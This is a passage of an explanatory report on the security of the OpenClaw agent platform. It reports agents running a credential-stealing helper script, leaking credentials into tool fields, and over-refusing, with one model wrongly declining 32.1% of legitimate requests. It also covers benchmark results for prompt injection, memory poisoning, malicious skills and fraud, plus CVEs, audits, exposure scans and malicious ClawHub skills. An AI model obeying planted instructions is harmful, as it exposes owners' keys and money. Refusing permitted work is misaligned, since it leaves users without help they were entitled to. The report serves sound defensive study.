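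Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often overall on SeClaw as on OpenClaw, but attacks through skills succeeded less often (18% against 54%) and attacks on stored memory and settings succeeded more often (31.7% against 10%). Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on some kinds of attack. Niu and colleagues attribute this to SeClaw's structured tools, because the model filled in their required fields with real credentials that it had previously left out of its messages.

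The choice of model matters much less when an attack doesn't pass through the model. Malicious plugins, which run as program code inside the Gateway, succeeded every time on the platforms that load them, whichever model was in use. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins bundled with skills. Wang, Tu and colleagues similarly found that, with Claude Opus 4.6, hostile instructions in a skill's text succeeded in 3.3% of trials, but hostile code in a skill's script succeeded in every trial.

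Following instructions well can also put a model at a disadvantage. In tests on NemoClaw by Niu and colleagues, the user asked the agent to run a helper script that secretly collected credentials. In 8 of 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the script and GPT-5.4 declined.

Newer models are still vulnerable to fraud. In *Multimodal-SEA*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as personal assistants in simulated apps, without OpenClaw. Another language model acted as the fraudster, using forged images, documents and websites over many turns of conversation. An attack succeeded if the logs showed that the user had lost money or control of sensitive information. Across 608 tasks, the success rate ranged from 7.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The attacks differ too much from those in the OpenClaw tests to compare the rates directly, but the gap between models is again wide.

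### What defences achieve

The easiest defence is to add text to the prompt. Wang, Xu and colleagues put markers around the input, which reduced the success rate of the most effective attack on Llama-3.1-70B from 66.8% to 33.5%. Surrounding the prompt with protective text reduced it to 22%. Both defences helped all three models but left a substantial risk.

The same added safety rules can work well with one model and hardly at all with another. He and colleagues gave two models five such rules. On Chinese-language tasks, the attack success rate fell from 34.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but only from 18% to 13% for MiniMax-M3. On English tasks, MiniMax-M3 did slightly worse with the rules than without them. GPT-5.6-Sol's miss rate for forged material on the Chinese tasks also rose, from 50.4% to 63.5%. The rules apparently made it more reluctant to act but no better at recognising forgeries.

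Wang, Tu and colleagues tested a security skill that makes the agent go through a checklist before acting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut the success rate of memory poisoning from 89.2% to 17.5%. Malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, down from 88.5%, because a script runs without the model applying the checklist to its contents.

Installing a defence does not guarantee that it stops the attacks it targets. SeClaw checks the agent's memory and can restore earlier versions of it, yet Niu and colleagues found that memory attacks succeeded against SeClaw only one percentage point less often than against OpenClaw. NemoClaw's separation of processes lowered the overall attack success rate by 1.8 points. SeClaw's biggest gain came largely from removing the feature that loads bundled plugins.

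*SecureClaw* (2026) reports the best result, for a defence that enforces a boundary around the model rather than relying on the model to resist attacks. No attack succeeded in 2,000 test cases with each of five models. When three of those models ran without the defence, attacks succeeded 49.8% to 85.4% of the time. This supports the case for putting controls outside the model.

If the 2,000 cases were independent, zero successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by 2,000). That limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, and an attacker who had studied the defence might try a different kind.

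### What defences cost

A test of a defence needs to measure how much legitimate work it blocks as well as how many attacks it stops. Wang, Tu and colleagues measured both for an instruction telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Averaged over four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. The share of legitimate changes that got through fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, malicious changes got through slightly more often than legitimate ones.

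This probably overstates the loss in daily use, where an owner could approve a pending change. But the owner would then have to tell a false note from a true one, which the models could not do.

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the tests by He and colleagues, but it also wrongly refused 32.1% of 84 legitimate requests. Some of its resistance to fraud may therefore come from a general reluctance to act.

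*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the widest comparison. The benchmark has 330 cases and covers seven agent systems at their default settings, with up to four models each: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One part tests whether outside content can plant hostile instructions in an agent's memory, settings or skills. Another starts with the instructions already planted and tests whether the agent acts on them. A program then checks the files and app records to determine whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task. The table gives averages for four of the systems.

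| System | Planting: attacks that succeeded | Planting: tasks completed | Acting: attacks that succeeded | Acting: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| NemoClaw (three models) | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that SeClaw and ZeroClaw, both built with security in mind, lose significant functionality. The averages support this for SeClaw, but how much ZeroClaw loses depends on the model. In the planting tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12% of attacks succeeded against ZeroClaw, compared with 54.7% against OpenClaw, while ZeroClaw completed 78.7% of tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 82.7%. With GPT-5.4, successful attacks fell by a similar amount, but completed tasks dropped from 76% to 57.3%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, ZeroClaw lost little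 functionality, but 63.3% of attacks still succeeded.

The completion figures come from runs that included an attack, so an agent that stops work when it notices something suspicious scores lower. A defence can also raise completion under attack by keeping the agent on its task. With *SecureClaw*, the five models completed 83.6% to 94.2% of their tasks. Of the three models tested without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most, at 31%.

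### From a success rate to a rate of harm

The choice of attacks can affect a test's results more than anything else. At most 1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two older benchmarks that Li and colleagues ran for comparison. On their own planting tests with OpenClaw, the rates were 64.7% and 62%. They built this benchmark from machine-generated cases and kept a case only if its attack had worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 generated samples, 20.1% of the planting cases and 46.1% of the acting cases had qualified. This selection makes the benchmark good for finding weaknesses and ranking systems, but its rates can't represent attacks in general.

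The results also depend partly on chance, so a single run of each case can mislead. In the benchmark run with OpenClaw and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the combination used for the selection, 81.3% of the planting attacks and 90.7% of the acting attacks succeeded.

The definition of a successful attack can also change the measured success rate. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection in agents generally, reports an average rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4% under a fixed rule. A failed attack can still do damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than nine in ten of the *INFUSE* attacks, yet the share of tasks it completed fell from 75% to 52.6% under attack.

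Testing with artificial accounts protects other people, but it makes it less certain that the results apply to real use. A real mailbox holds years of correspondence that could make a forged request look more plausible or more obviously wrong. A real owner may also notice a strange action and stop it, or approve it out of habit.

The software also changes quickly. Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw midway through their two-week study because scheduled jobs were failing. Niu and colleagues tested a release more than five months older than OpenClaw 2.0, so their figures can't show whether the later version is safer.

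Even a perfectly representative success rate would not be a rate of harm. The expected number of successful attacks is

items read × share of items that contain an attack × success rate

and these tests measure only the success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent reads 1,000 emails and web pages a month and that 60% of attacks succeed. If one item in 10,000 contains an attack, the owner can expect 0.06 successful attacks a month, or about one every 17 months. If one item in 100 does, the figure is six a month. The amount of harm then depends on what the agent can reach and whether anybody stops it in time.

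A low success rate may also give little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, close to the rate for Claude Opus 5 on the English fraud tasks, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

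## What code audits and vulnerability records show

Most of the attacks in those tests worked by misleading the model, which no update to OpenClaw can rule out. OpenClaw also has ordinary software flaws in the code that checks logins, opens files and enforces permissions. The maintainers can fix these flaws, and an attack that relies on one stops working once the owner installs the fixed version.

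Vulnerability records mostly cover ordinary software flaws, partly because OpenClaw's early security policy put prompt injection out of scope. The policy also excluded exposing the software to the public internet and using it in ways the documentation advises against. Under these rules, a report that an agent had obeyed a hostile email would not have led to an advisory unless the email also bypassed a check in the code. The scarcity of prompt injection in the records is therefore not evidence that it rarely works.

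A patch can still limit what a misled model can do. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory from May, concerns a check that should have stopped the model from changing the Gateway's saved settings. The maintainers kept the severity rating at high, even though only the owner could reach the function, because the model "is not a trusted principal". The corrected version permits only certain changes, so an attacker who fools the model gains less, though the model is as easy to fool as before.

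### Two flaws from January 2026

A CVE is a numbered public record of one disclosed flaw. Two early CVEs for OpenClaw have the same severity score, 8.8 out of 10, but the flaws posed very different risks to an ordinary owner. The maintainers fixed both in version 2026.1.29.

CVE-2026-25253 let a crafted link make OpenClaw's control page, which runs in the owner's browser, send the Gateway's access token to an attacker. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attacker could then change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the computer. The attacker needed no account or earlier access, but the owner had to click the link or visit a malicious page. The default setting, which accepts connections only from the same machine, gave no protection because the owner's browser made the connection.

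The fix came out on 30 January, The Hacker News reported in *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, published its entry, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), on 1 February. On 3 February the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed, according to GCVE (2026), another database. Owners thus had four days between the fix and official confirmation that somebody had shown how to exploit the flaw.

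MITRE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox that let a logged-in user who controlled certain settings influence the commands OpenClaw ran inside a container. The flaw affected only installations where the owner had turned the sandbox on, as Snyk notes in *Command Injection Affecting openclaw package* (2026), so a default installation was not vulnerable. CISA recorded no exploitation. The maintainers added tests to catch the flaw if it returned, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026).

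*CVE-2026-25253* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), both from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, give the two flaws the same score. The scoring formula probably explains the tie, because it multiplies a weight for the access an attacker needs beforehand by a weight for the victim's involvement. An attack that needs a click but no login gets 0.85 × 0.62, and one that needs a basic login but no click gets 0.62 × 0.85. The base score also leaves out how many people use the affected feature, and in January an owner with default settings had good reason to worry only about the first flaw.

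### What the totals count

Steinberger wrote in a post for OpenClaw that, by the project's own count, about 12 security advisories a day were opened on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026.

| | All reports | Reports marked critical |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) |

Later totals are higher but have a different scope. Radical Notion, a site that compiles vulnerability data, lists 680 CVE records for OpenClaw products, including a Windows companion program and the ClawHub registry. Another compilation, *openclaw — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, gives a total of 581 in its heading but 428 in its description. The description also wrongly calls OpenClaw a platform for gathering threat intelligence, so these automated totals deserve some caution.

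The counts differ partly because many advisories start without a CVE number. Socket, a software security company, reported that the project published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of going viral, and that only some had CVE numbers. Another company, VulnCheck, then asked to assign numbers to 170 of the rest, citing interest from its clients. A CVE total can therefore keep rising as old flaws receive numbers, though the maintainers may already have fixed many of them.

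A high count can also reflect how many people are looking for flaws, and an obscure agent with the same flaws as OpenClaw might have no records. Steinberger writes that every CVE against OpenClaw is a "career trophy", and security companies have a similar incentive. AISLE, which searches code with an AI system, has advertised itself as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures. AI has also made reports easier to write. In January 2026 the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after a flood of technical-sounding submissions that described nothing exploitable.

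Scrutiny can't be the whole explanation, though, because people can find only flaws that exist. Even after the maintainers rejected more than half of the reports from a period of less than four months, 535 remained. The project was also adding code very quickly, with more than 80,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub by 26 August, or roughly 290 a day since the first release.

The 746 rejected reports are harder to interpret. Steinberger's examples of bad ones include complaints that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code and that a dangerous optional mode is dangerous. These describe what OpenClaw is for, so he is right that they aren't bugs. But the maintainers judge each report against their own description of what the software should do, and behaviour they regard as intended may still surprise an owner who hasn't read that description. "Invalid" means that the code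 behaved as the maintainers intended, but that behaviour may still be unsafe.

Radical Notion's two most common categories of flaw are incorrect authorisation, where the software checks permission wrongly, and missing authorisation, where it doesn't check at all. The next most common flaws let someone make the software contact an address or open a file that should be off limits. None of the CVEs is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. This is mildly reassuring, but CISA can list a flaw only if someone has detected and reported its exploitation, and few owners of personal agents keep the logs or have the training to detect an attack.

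### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit is more systematic than individual reports, which depend on what outsiders happen to find. In September 2026 OpenClaw announced that Trail of Bits, a security company, had completed a broad audit of the project. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme's engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 fixes across 19 projects in its first week.

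AI models search the code for possible flaws, and engineers then separate the real ones from plausible false alarms. OpenAI says each engagement starts with a consultation with the maintainers, who receive findings only after a security engineer has reviewed them. The engineers also help write patches and tests. For OpenClaw, they used workflows built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Review by engineers is the main difference from the spring, when the maintainers had to sort large numbers of reports themselves.

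The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The figures are from the project's own recap, as summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). ClawBeat publishes AI-written digests of news about OpenClaw. It lists four recurring causes, to which the examples below are invented illustrations:

- Permissions did not carry over correctly when a request took several steps. Someone with limited rights might ask for something, the agent might pass part of the work to a second agent, and the second agent might work without the limits.
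- The software had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name could miss the others.
- The software checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
- Tasks that ran for a long time could keep access that the owner had since withdrawn.

All four concern authorisation, which fits the pattern in the CVE records. A July advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026), describes a real case similar to the last one. After an owner reloaded the secrets that protect connections to the chat services Slack and Zalo, OpenClaw could keep accepting the old ones for a time.

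Agents are especially prone to this kind of mistake. A typical website answers a request in a fraction of a second, so one permission check at the start is usually enough. An agent may work on a request for an hour, start other agents and change its plan, so the original check may no longer apply. ClawBeat concludes from the recap that permissions should be checked again while a task runs, so that withdrawing access takes effect at once.

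The maintainers fixed what ClawBeat called "all actionable issues" in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS. LTS (long-term support) is a slower line of releases for people who want fixes without constant change. "Actionable" may exclude behaviour that the maintainers consider intended.

OpenAI is a partner in the programme behind this audit and a major donor to the OpenClaw Foundation, and it employs Steinberger. The audit confirmed 24 flaws, so it does not look like a whitewash. OpenAI's ties are more relevant to the audit's scope, which engineers and maintainers agree on at the start and which determines what goes unexamined.

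The absence of critical findings is good news for a project that had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April, but critical vulnerabilities may remain. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer of another project who had commissioned a security audit the year before and had since received countless AI-generated ones. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in that project in four days.

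### The dispute over defaults in version 2.0

Critics of version 2.0 objected to deliberate design choices rather than the kind of coding errors the audit covered. The technology news site The Register published *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) on 31 August, the day after the release. According to ClawBeat's digest of the article, The Register complained that the new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk and that the sandbox is off by default.

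OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, a page of the project's documentation, confirms the complaint about the sandbox. To protect stored secrets, OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends that owners encrypt the whole disk and restrict the folder to their own user account. It treats disk access as the trust boundary, so anyone who can read the files is considered already inside that boundary.

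Full-disk encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop that is switched off. It does much less once the owner has logged in, because every program running under that account can read the files, including malware that collects saved passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance, an international industry association, had already found credentials in unencrypted files in an earlier version and recommended using the operating system's own protected store for passwords.

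Encrypting the store would give only limited protection, because OpenClaw has to decrypt a key to use it, and a hijacked agent can then misuse the key without reading the file. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues that the agent should not be given the keys at all, and that services should instead delegate limited rights to it. The argument is sound for the same reason, though it also suits Auth0's business, which sells products for managing logins.

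Version 2.0 improved some of this. TechSpot reported that OpenClaw now masks requests for credentials, which keeps secrets out of the chat history and the model's input, and that owners can connect the password manager 1Password. One-time approvals expire if an automated task changes its behaviour. The installer also stops before creating an installation that is open to the network without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. Masking protects only credentials that an owner enters through the new feature. The agent can still read a password stored in a project's configuration file, as in the leak that Akhond and colleagues reconstructed.

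The main argument for leaving the sandbox off is usefulness. In the documented configuration, a sandboxed agent has no network connection, has a separate workspace instead of the owner's files, and can't use the browser or schedule jobs. A newcomer who installed OpenClaw to handle email would probably think it was broken. A middle setting sandboxes every session except the owner's main one. This would contain an attack through a group chat, but not one through an email that the agent reads for its owner. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but says it materially reduces what the agent can reach when the model makes a mistake.

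Both defaults follow from the maintainers' original model of one trusted operator. OpenClaw has since widened that model to include teams whose members trust one another, and it now counts group chats as a supported use. It treats anyone who can change the Gateway's settings as a trusted operator. Owners can give colleagues different roles, but OpenClaw calls these roles "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation", so they don't protect users from one another. Version 2.0 added sessions that several people can share, and Help Net Security reports that the developers are equally direct about the limits of the sharing controls.

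Steinberger used this model to answer *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues. He objects that they ran the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad use of the command line and no sandbox, then presented the failures as what users get out of the box. He is right that the administrator rights and disabled guardrails were not default settings, but a default installation does have broad use of the command line and no sandbox.

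The security model is coherent, and the maintainers state it openly, but it relies on owners to know it. That was reasonable when most owners were programmers running the agent for themselves, but it is less so now that the project has simplified installation for beginners. CertiK, a security company, advised non-technical users to wait for more mature, hardened versions.

### From one version to the installed copies

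An audit can show that skilled people found and confirmed certain flaws in a particular version of the code, but not how many they missed. Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenClaw receives 290 commits a day, or almost 9,000 a month, and any of them could introduce a new flaw. The project runs automated tests and security scans on proposed changes, which should catch some of these flaws.

The audit may make matters slightly worse for owners who haven't updated, because attackers can learn from a published fix where older copies are weak. Copies from before 30 January are still open to the attack through a link. Owners have had some reason to hesitate about updating. OpenClaw has written about a "rough week" around two releases in April and about how hard it was to get updates right. The long-term support line and a new update method meant to preserve a working agent may make people more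 willing to install fixes. Neither helps with copies that their owners have forgotten about, and scans of the internet have found many old installations.

A fully updated copy can also be badly configured. In October 2026, a user tested version 2026.9.3, which is newer than the releases with the audit's fixes, on a Mac Mini with a small local model. According to ClawBeat's digest of *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), the agent ran commands on the computer and read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder, though it refused one request to create a file there. This was one person's trial, and the user gave the instructions, so it shows what the agent could reach but not how easily an attacker could direct it.

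The sandbox was off and web access was on in that trial, and nothing in it required a flaw in the code. OpenClaw includes a command that inspects an installation's settings. When the user ran it before the trial, it flagged the combination of those two settings as critical.

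## What scans of installations and skill markets found

Researchers can count the OpenClaw installations that are reachable from the public internet, though they can't inspect the settings of most installations. A scanning company sends a short request to every public internet address and examines the replies. OpenClaw is easy to recognise because its control page, where the owner manages the agent, has a distinctive title and format.

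A reply to a scan shows only that a stranger can reach an installation's page. Cutler (2026), in *OpenClaw in the Wild: Mapping the Public Exposure of a Viral AI Assistant*, counted installations for the scanning company Censys and found that most still required an access token, so a visitor without one could not get past the login screen.

Some logins were weak, though. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post for the security company Bitsight, Cruz reports that OpenClaw accepted "a" as a password. Some owners also routed outside traffic through another program on the same computer, which made every visitor seem to be connecting from that computer and could leave the agent with no login. MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January, read credentials for connected applications and got an agent to run its skills.

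Scans miss installations that accept only local connections or that owners reach through a private tunnel. The counts therefore do not measure how many people use OpenClaw or how many have suffered an attack.

### Why the counts differ so much

Most of the published figures come from a few security companies, and other organisations repeat them. McKerchar's *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, written for the security company Sophos, cites "over 30,000", which matches Cruz's total. SecurityScorecard announced its results in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact numbers.

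The Chinese companies QiAnXin and Qihoo 360 made their own counts. Guo and Chi (2026) report QiAnXin's count in their Global Times article, *最新报告显示:“龙虾”部署最集中的国家是美国和中国*. CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026) reports Qihoo 360's.

VentureBeat and *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describe searches that outsiders ran on Censys's database. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) give Censys's own later counts. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a Chinese university's advice on using OpenClaw safely, gives the figure of over 340,000.

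| Who counted | Date in 2026 | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys (Cutler) | 31 January | Control pages visible on one date, found by title | 21,639 |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct instances, added up over daily scans | over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard (Infosecurity Magazine) | early February | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard (CyberDesserts) | later in February | Instances, at the reported peak | 135,000 |
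| QiAnXin (Guo and Chi) | 13 March | Instances, on 149,703 addresses | 232,958 |
| Etay Maor, searching Censys (VentureBeat) | 24 March | Results of a live search | almost 500,000 |
| Unnamed (university notice) | March | "Public security monitoring data" | over 340,000 |
| Qihoo 360 (CnTechPost) | 30 March | Publicly accessible instances | over 170,000 |
| CyberDesserts, searching Censys | 31 March | Instances that answered a scan that day | 63,070 |
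| Censys (Pogorelec) | 7 April | Control panels | 85,478 |
| Censys (Sabin) | published in October | Control panels | over 54,000 |

The counts differ partly because Cruz included every distinct instance that appeared in any daily scan, while Cutler's smaller figure is for a single date. An agent that somebody tried for one day counts as much in Cruz's total as one that stayed online. Cutler searched for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, so the smaller figure may also leave out copies that already showed the new name.

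Duplicates explain some of the remaining gap. QiAnXin found about 1.6 instances per internet address and SecurityScorecard about 1.4. One server can run several agents, but a scan may also count one agent several times if it answers in more than one place. But QiAnXin's 149,703 addresses far exceed any count Censys reported, so duplicates can't explain the whole gap.

The figure of almost 500,000 is the hardest to believe. Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, ran the search during an interview with VentureBeat and said the number had been 230,000 a week earlier. Two weeks later, Censys itself counted 85,478 control panels. VentureBeat doesn't give Maor's search terms, but a loose search could count the same machine more than once under different names, or include pages that merely mention OpenClaw.

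The university's figure can't be checked because its notice gives no source or collection date for the data. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, a notice from another Chinese college, cites SecurityScorecard for its figure of 135,000. The university's larger figure may come from a public list of exposed agents. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, from AI Insight Log, describes such a list with 250,586 entries, but nothing in the university's notice connects its figure to that list.

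Scans can also mistake decoys for real agents. Security researchers run fake installations, known as honeypots, to see who attacks them, and neither Cutler nor Cruz describes removing these. Cruz also found that a popular map said to show OpenClaw installations came from a map of terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

Censys's own series gives the best estimate of how exposure changed, although its search methods may have changed too. Censys saw two exposed control panels six days after the first release that had one, on 5 January. The count reached 85,478 by 7 April, then fell by more than a third to just over 54,000. This newest figure comes from an October report whose data on AI software run to July.

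CyberDesserts reports a much earlier fall, of 53% between February and the end of March, and attributes it partly to security warnings. But it compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with a search of Censys's data, and Censys's own counts were still rising in that period. CyberDesserts also points out that an agent drops out of the count when its owner closes its port to the internet, but keeps all its permissions and can still read a hostile email.

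The same search found about half of the 63,070 instances on the cloud services of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Guo and Chi report that the United States and China together had more than 65% of the instances in QiAnXin's count.

### From reachable to vulnerable

A reachable installation is easier to attack if it runs a version with a known flaw. Estimates of how many ran one varied as widely as the counts of reachable installations.

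SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of installations as open to an attack that runs code on the host computer. This matches a later snapshot of 42,900 addresses in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*. Infosecurity Magazine, covering the same research, reported that 63% of deployments were vulnerable. QiAnXin put the share at just under 9% in mid-March, after owners had had six weeks to install the January fixes.

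Conscia, an IT services company, cites a study by the security researcher Maor Dayan, who found 42,665 exposed instances and actively verified that 5,194 of them (about 12%) were vulnerable. This is probably the most reliable of the early estimates because it doesn't rely on version numbers alone, which don't show whether an attack would work.

SecurityScorecard also linked exposed instances to earlier breaches. At first it linked 549 of 40,214 instances (1.4%). When the total had passed 135,000, it linked more than 53,000 (about 39%), according to the software vendor Admin By Request. New break-ins are unlikely to explain the increase, so SecurityScorecard may have changed how it matched instances to breach records. Many of these agents also run on rented cloud servers, whose addresses pass from one customer to another, so a breach linked to an address may have happened before OpenClaw was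 there.

Attackers look for these installations. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy who saw the first probes within minutes, some of them from people who evidently knew OpenClaw's code. According to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were probing OpenClaw's default port on 31 March, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so not all of these addresses were looking for OpenClaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of suspicious traffic, recorded 52 requests for AI tools, including OpenClaw, in about five weeks from 10 March, apparently from a single actor.

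### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers can compromise an installation without reaching it over the internet by persuading its owner to install a malicious skill. Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that the company found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. According to VentureBeat, 335 of the malicious skills belonged to one campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc.

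Later totals were higher, but the registry had also grown. One scan found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *ASTELD* credits the scan to the security company Bitdefender, while VentureBeat credits it to Koi. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for over 800 malicious skills and says they made up roughly 20% of the registry. That share would be right only if ClawHub had about 4,000 skills at the time.

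The largest total comes from Antiy, a Chinese security company. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy had attributed 1,184 skills to twelve publisher accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. VentureBeat dates the smaller total of 824 to mid-February, so the two totals can't come from the same running count. Antiy may have included skills that the registry had already removed, or counted copies differently.

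Checking by hand produces much smaller numbers. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats in skill markets, scanned an archive of ClawHub and confirmed 76 skills as highly malicious, meaning they installed malware, stole data or did something comparable. There wasn't time to review every flagged skill, so the true number was probably higher. But the study counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or account.

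Most of these skills were built to steal passwords and keys. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings to raise them in the listings. Once installed, the skills infected Mac and Windows computers with programs that stole keys for AI services, passwords saved in browsers and data from cryptocurrency wallets. *ASTELD* describes a skill that looked like a weather assistant but stole the agent's stored keys.

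A few skills changed the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes one that made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's prompt to give it a new identity and new goals. Such cases are less typical, since the collection comes mostly from a few large campaigns. A total in the hundreds can be the work of a handful of attackers who published many variants.

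### Careless skills

Many more skills are carelessly written than malicious. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an audit by the security company Snyk that found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of published skills. VentureBeat reports that Snyk found critical flaws in 13.4% of 3,984 skills. Such a flaw might expose a password without the skill's author intending any harm. Counting these skills as malicious would give a rate of malicious skills several times higher than Koi's audit found.

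Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted more than 127 skills that ask for private keys or passwords, including the master passwords of password managers. A payment skill may need a payment key, so the request alone doesn't prove bad intent. Another 179 skills download unsigned, password-protected programs from GitHub, and an owner has no good way to tell what these programs will do before running them.

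In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured the whole registry after its fastest growth. Listings rose from 33,399 on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85% mentioned at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or using the network. Most useful skills need such capabilities, so mentioning them isn't a fault in itself. But 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment, so a new user has little evidence that anyone else has looked at them.

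Download counts don't fill that gap. Attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign had already inflated the download counts of their own skills, and the top tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads.

### What vetting has added

When ClawHavoc began, anyone with a skill file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes several automated checks that the registry displayed by late June. They include VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines, and SkillSpector, which looks for problems specific to skills, such as overly broad instructions or exposed credentials. A language model also rates each skill "OK", "Note" or "Concern" on five points, including how it installs itself.

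The checks cover nearly every skill but often disagree. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners: a language-model scanner, a static analyser (which examines files without running them) and VirusTotal. Of the 61,990 skills rated by all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were for "suspicious" rather than "malicious" skills. The language-model scanner labelled only one skill malicious, and VirusTotal labelled 210, or about 0.3%.

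That percentage is far below the 12% in Koi's February report, but the comparison can't show how much safer the market became, because the two figures use different definitions and the registry was more than twenty times larger by June. VirusTotal also misses a lot, as the second part of the study shows.

For that part, the researchers could use only the 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to the version the scanners had rated. Two reviewers labelled 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, whether or not it was malicious. The table compares the scanners, with the results weighted to represent all 276 skills.

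| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flags that it caught | Share of its own flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 67.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 50.7% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 74.8% |

Even a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence of safety. The reviewers' judgments imply that 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged still deserved a closer look. The 276 skills had not changed since March, so these rates may not hold for newer listings. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can replace a reliable judgment.

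Malicious skills kept appearing after the checks were in place. When Xiong and Zhang took their June snapshot, on 22 June, each of the three scanners had rated at least 97% of the listings. Three days later, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new group of malicious skills on ClawHub, including two password stealers for Mac computers.

### Use on company machines

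Internet scans reveal little about what employees install at work, because most office computers are behind a company firewall. Security software on those computers can detect OpenClaw whether or not it is reachable from outside, and it sends back reports that vendors call telemetry.

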